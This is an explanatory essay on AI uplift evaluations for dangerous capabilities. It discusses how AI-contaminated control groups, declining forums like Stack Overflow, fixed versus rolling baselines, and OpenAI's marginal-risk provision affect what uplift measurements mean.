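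Even then, a small uplift doesn't mean that AI is harmless, as these invented success rates at a dangerous task show.

| Invented situation | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No public guides or forums | 10% | 88% |
| Public guides and forums | 90% | 92% |

AI adds only 2 percentage points to the success rate of people who already have the guides and forums, and the guides and forums add only 4 points for people who already have AI. Each looks almost irrelevant when measured this way, but removing both would cut the success rate from 92% to 10%.

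If the control group succeeds 90% of the time and AI adds only 2 points, officials would do better to look for an obstacle that people face whichever route they take, such as suppliers' checks on who is buying. They would also need to know the control group's success rate, which a report giving only the uplift would leave out.

But a high success rate in a control group isn't always alarming. More than half of Active Site's internet group succeeded at cell culture, but that is a routine research skill, and few of them completed all three core tasks. Before concluding that a high baseline means high danger, an evaluator has to check how much of the harmful project the task represents and whether people could get everything else they would need.

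## Keeping the baseline current

In 2021, an evaluator could have recruited almost anyone for a comparison group without AI assistants. AI has since spread into search engines, forums and free software, and many potential participants use it every day, so researchers who want an AI-free baseline now have to construct one.

### AI inside the baseline

Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports them on 13.7% of searches. TechNews' *Google 從「網路入口」變「終點站」，AI 搜尋繼續改變上網方式* (2026) cites data from the market research firm Similarweb that put the share at 43%, up from 15% a year earlier. The two figures probably differ because they come from different samples of searches. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* also reports summaries on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. This is the most useful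 detail for uplift studies, because a beginner who is stuck is likely to type a question.

The summaries also make people less likely to visit the pages below them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found this in browsing data from March 2025. In a randomized experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, the summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Google also offers AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. It accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October data, as Goodwin (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*. A control group allowed to use "only Google" therefore has AI help unless the researchers block it, as Active Site's researchers did.

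Some forum answers are probably AI-written too. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore", in 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. From spring 2023, these words appeared about 14% more often than the earlier trend predicted. The rise was about 29% on the third of sites where people edited answers least, but there was no rise on the third where they edited most, which included the role-playing games site.

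Liu couldn't observe who used AI, and people may pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without pasting its answers. The data also end in March 2024. But the differences between sites are a good reason not to apply one average to every forum.

Open-source software has changed as well. The committee behind ROS, a widely used set of tools for programming robots, issued *Guidelines for AI-Assisted Contributions in the ROS Project* after a "recent uptick" in contributions written by language models. PX4's *AI Coding Assistants* allows contributors to the drone autopilot to use AI but requires them to name the tool and model. According to the same document, reviewers "cannot reliably detect AI usage", so the record depends on contributors' honesty.

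At ArduPilot, the other large open-source autopilot project, AI already seems routine among the core developers. ArduPilot (2026) published notes from a June call with six participants. Several of the changes they discussed came from code branches with "claude" in their names. One developer asked whether to start posting AI-written reviews, and others agreed as long as the reviews were short and rarely wrong. The same developer said Claude had found mistakes in another contribution, which the team merged anyway out of haste.

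An evaluator can usually still download the 2021 version of an open-source program, but can't recruit people as they were in 2021. PPC Land reports that 51% of professional developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used AI tools daily. Hobbyists may differ, but many have surely learned some of what they know from a chatbot, and they keep that knowledge in a trial where they can't use one.

Open-weight models make AI even harder to exclude. The best ones are some months behind the leading closed models, and nobody can recall downloaded copies. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected more cheating in uplift trials than in drug trials, where the control group can't easily get the drug. Other interviewees suggested restricted laptops or a post-study amnesty for participants who admitted using AI. These measures protect a trial's control group, but they don't show what people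 would be doing if AI had never arrived.

### What has happened to public forums

The best-studied forum is Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer questions. People posted about 2.18 million questions there in 2016, 1.34 million in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025, according to PPC Land. In July 2026 they posted 1,442. The counts leave out deleted questions, so the true fall is probably a little steeper.

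AI can't explain all of this. The yearly total had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and ChatGPT was available only for the last month of that period. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes to the site's AI rules complicate the later figures. Still, the total fell by 92% in the next three years, much faster than before.

Studies with a comparison group have found smaller effects, partly because they cover earlier periods. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) list several in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. One found a 25% drop in activity on Stack Overflow compared with other websites, and another found an average drop of 14%.

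Easy questions declined first. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to grade 54,600 Python programming questions. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT's release to 7% three years later. Most of that change was in topics the forum had already covered thoroughly.

Advanced questions rose from 15% to 54% of the total, but their number must have fallen sharply. If those shares held across the whole site, people asked roughly 17,000 advanced questions a month in 2022 and 1,800 in December 2025.

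Many volunteers have stopped answering questions on Stack Overflow. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) tracked 7,308 users who had answered questions there before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, 4,506 of them posted no answers, and only 611 other users started answering. Some of those who stopped would have left anyway. Those who stayed answered about as often as before.

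On a smaller forum for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. The typical wait for a first answer rose from about 3 hours to almost 13, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). But AI didn't start the loss of expertise there. In 2020 the most established members wrote 53.5% of the answers that askers accepted, but by 2022 they wrote only 10.9%.

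Ibrahim and Zaki found a different pattern on Reddit, where they compared 26 communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and computer repair, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the data ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%. No fall had appeared by 2024–25 either, although changes at Google and Reddit make that period harder to interpret.

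They also ran their analysis on 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Different types of community were already diverging so quickly that some comparisons showed apparent effects as large as the published ones. Some of the effects that earlier studies attributed to AI may therefore have been part of an older trend.

Hobbyists appear in this study only as the comparison group. If AI had reduced posting equally in the hobby and advice communities, the result would have been zero. The hobby group includes 3D printing and home brewing, but no community devoted to drones, rocketry or DIY biology.

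Any account of what has happened on those forums is therefore partly guesswork. A beginner's question about setting up a common autopilot resembles the easy, well-covered questions that disappeared from Stack Overflow, so drone forums may well have lost many of those. Hobbyists also post photographs and projects because they enjoy showing them to other people, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for that audience. Rocketry mentors and community labs work mostly in person, so the Stack Overflow figures are of little use for predicting their future.

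### When AI replaces other help

A forum that loses its volunteers still has its archive. Stack Overflow's archive holds roughly 24 million questions. A control group that can read but not post gets nearly as much help with old problems as before, but the archive becomes less useful every year for new equipment or software.

When hobbyist forums decline, AI's measured uplift can grow even if the AI doesn't improve. In an invented example, 40% of beginners succeeded at a task in 2021 with help from a busy forum. By 2026 the forum is nearly empty, and only 30% succeed without AI, while 50% succeed with it. A trial in 2026 would correctly measure an uplift of 20 percentage points. But beginners' success rate has risen only 10 points since 2021, because half of the measured uplift replaces help that people used to give one another.

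Beginners in this example now also depend on AI. If it became unavailable, they would do worse than beginners did in 2021, at least until the volunteers came back.

The forum's decline also removes a check on dangerous projects. Its members would have taught a newcomer ordinary skills but might have asked what the project was for. A person who learns the same skills from a chatbot never meets those members, and success rates don't measure the loss of that check.

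### Fixed-date and rolling baselines

A fixed-date baseline includes only the tools available in a stated year, such as 2021 in OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A rolling baseline includes whatever is available at the time of the test. The table uses invented data to show how differently the two baselines treat the same series of releases.

| What people use | Success rate | Gain over the previous row | Gain over 2021 |
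|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 10% | – | – |
| First AI model | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second AI model | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third AI model | 22% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Fourth AI model | 26% | 4 points | 16 points |

If a gain had to reach 10 points to be material, the third model would qualify against the fixed baseline, but no release would qualify against the rolling one, even though the success rate more than doubles.

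One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. Each comparison can be accurate, but the reference point keeps moving, so nobody sees how far people's abilities have risen in total.

The same researchers warn that an outdated baseline can mislead too. Taking AI away from people today doesn't recreate the conditions of 2021. Forums that were active then may have lost their volunteers, and people who have relied on AI for years may search the web less skilfully than they once did. Repeating an old trial each time a new model appears is also expensive, because researchers would have to recruit and pay new participants.

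Using a fixed baseline date also counts other progress, such as better drones, as AI's contribution. Once a model has clearly passed the threshold, later models of similar or greater ability will pass it too. Passing it still shows that safeguards are necessary, but no longer helps anyone judge what the next release adds.

The choice of baseline year also matters, because a recent year leaves out everything AI had added before then. The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI would already have been very close to its threshold for speeding up AI research if it had used a 2021 baseline instead of a 2024 one.

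### Adjusting to rivals' releases

OpenAI uses a fixed date to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, but it lets the strength of those safeguards depend partly on other companies. Its Preparedness Framework includes a section on marginal risk, which covers a rival that releases a model with High or Critical capability (OpenAI's two danger levels) and lacks comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust its own requirements in that area on three conditions:

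- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Even without such an adjustment, OpenAI's internal safety group considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

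There is a reasonable case for this kind of provision. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, strict refusals by OpenAI's model may do little to stop a determined attacker, but would still inconvenience legitimate users, including amateur biologists with harmless questions. thezvi also thinks the public acknowledgement creates good incentives, because it would draw attention to the company that behaved recklessly first.

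But he thinks a company could easily use the provision as an excuse, especially when the rival's model is much weaker. He would require OpenAI to name the rival and explain what the rival did wrong. He also worries that two companies could each call the other reckless. To prevent this, he suggests having a trusted third party check that the company's model is no more capable than the rival's and that the company has all of the rival's safeguards and more.

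OpenAI's third condition limits a race to the bottom by requiring its safeguards to stay more protective than a rival's, but that is a low standard if the rival has almost none. The first condition is the more important limit, and it depends on OpenAI's own judgement of what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. Several companies could each make a small adjustment that seemed harmless by itself.

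Even if a dangerous model is available somewhere, many people may be unable to use it. A large open-weight model can require expensive hardware and some technical skill, whereas a chatbot works in a browser. If a rival later fixes its safeguards, the company that relaxed its own could also become the easiest source of help.

### Matching the baseline to the decision

The right baseline depends on what the person making the decision can change. Everything else that will be available anyway belongs in the comparison.

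A company deciding whether to release one model can't withdraw its rivals' models or close a forum, so it needs to know what its own release would add to them. A rolling baseline shows this if it includes only alternatives that the company's likely users could use. Reflection's comparison with Kimi K3 fits this decision. To avoid the boiling-frog problem, readers also need the total change since a fixed date, or at least the success rates themselves.

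A government setting policy for AI as a whole can regulate all the companies at once. If it accepted each company's comparison with the others, it would miss their combined effect, which it can change. A baseline without AI suits this decision better, and the most practical approximation is a baseline fixed at a date before AI assistants spread. The government still can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so it also needs a current baseline to estimate what new rules could achieve.

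Suppliers, shops and community labs can't remove AI from the world. A supplier deciding which customers to check needs to know what people can do today with AI, forums and everything else, and how much harder it would be without the supplier's products. Knowing how people managed in 2021 is little help. A community lab also needs current information to tell whether newcomers with chatbots are attempting projects that once required years of training.

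Communities can also change the baseline through their own rules. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 18 Stack Exchange sites that banned AI-generated content within five months of ChatGPT's release. Compared with similar sites, the number of questions rose by 13% on average, while the share that received an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3%. These effects appeared only on sites outside science and technology, so they are weak evidence that a similar ban would revive a drone forum.
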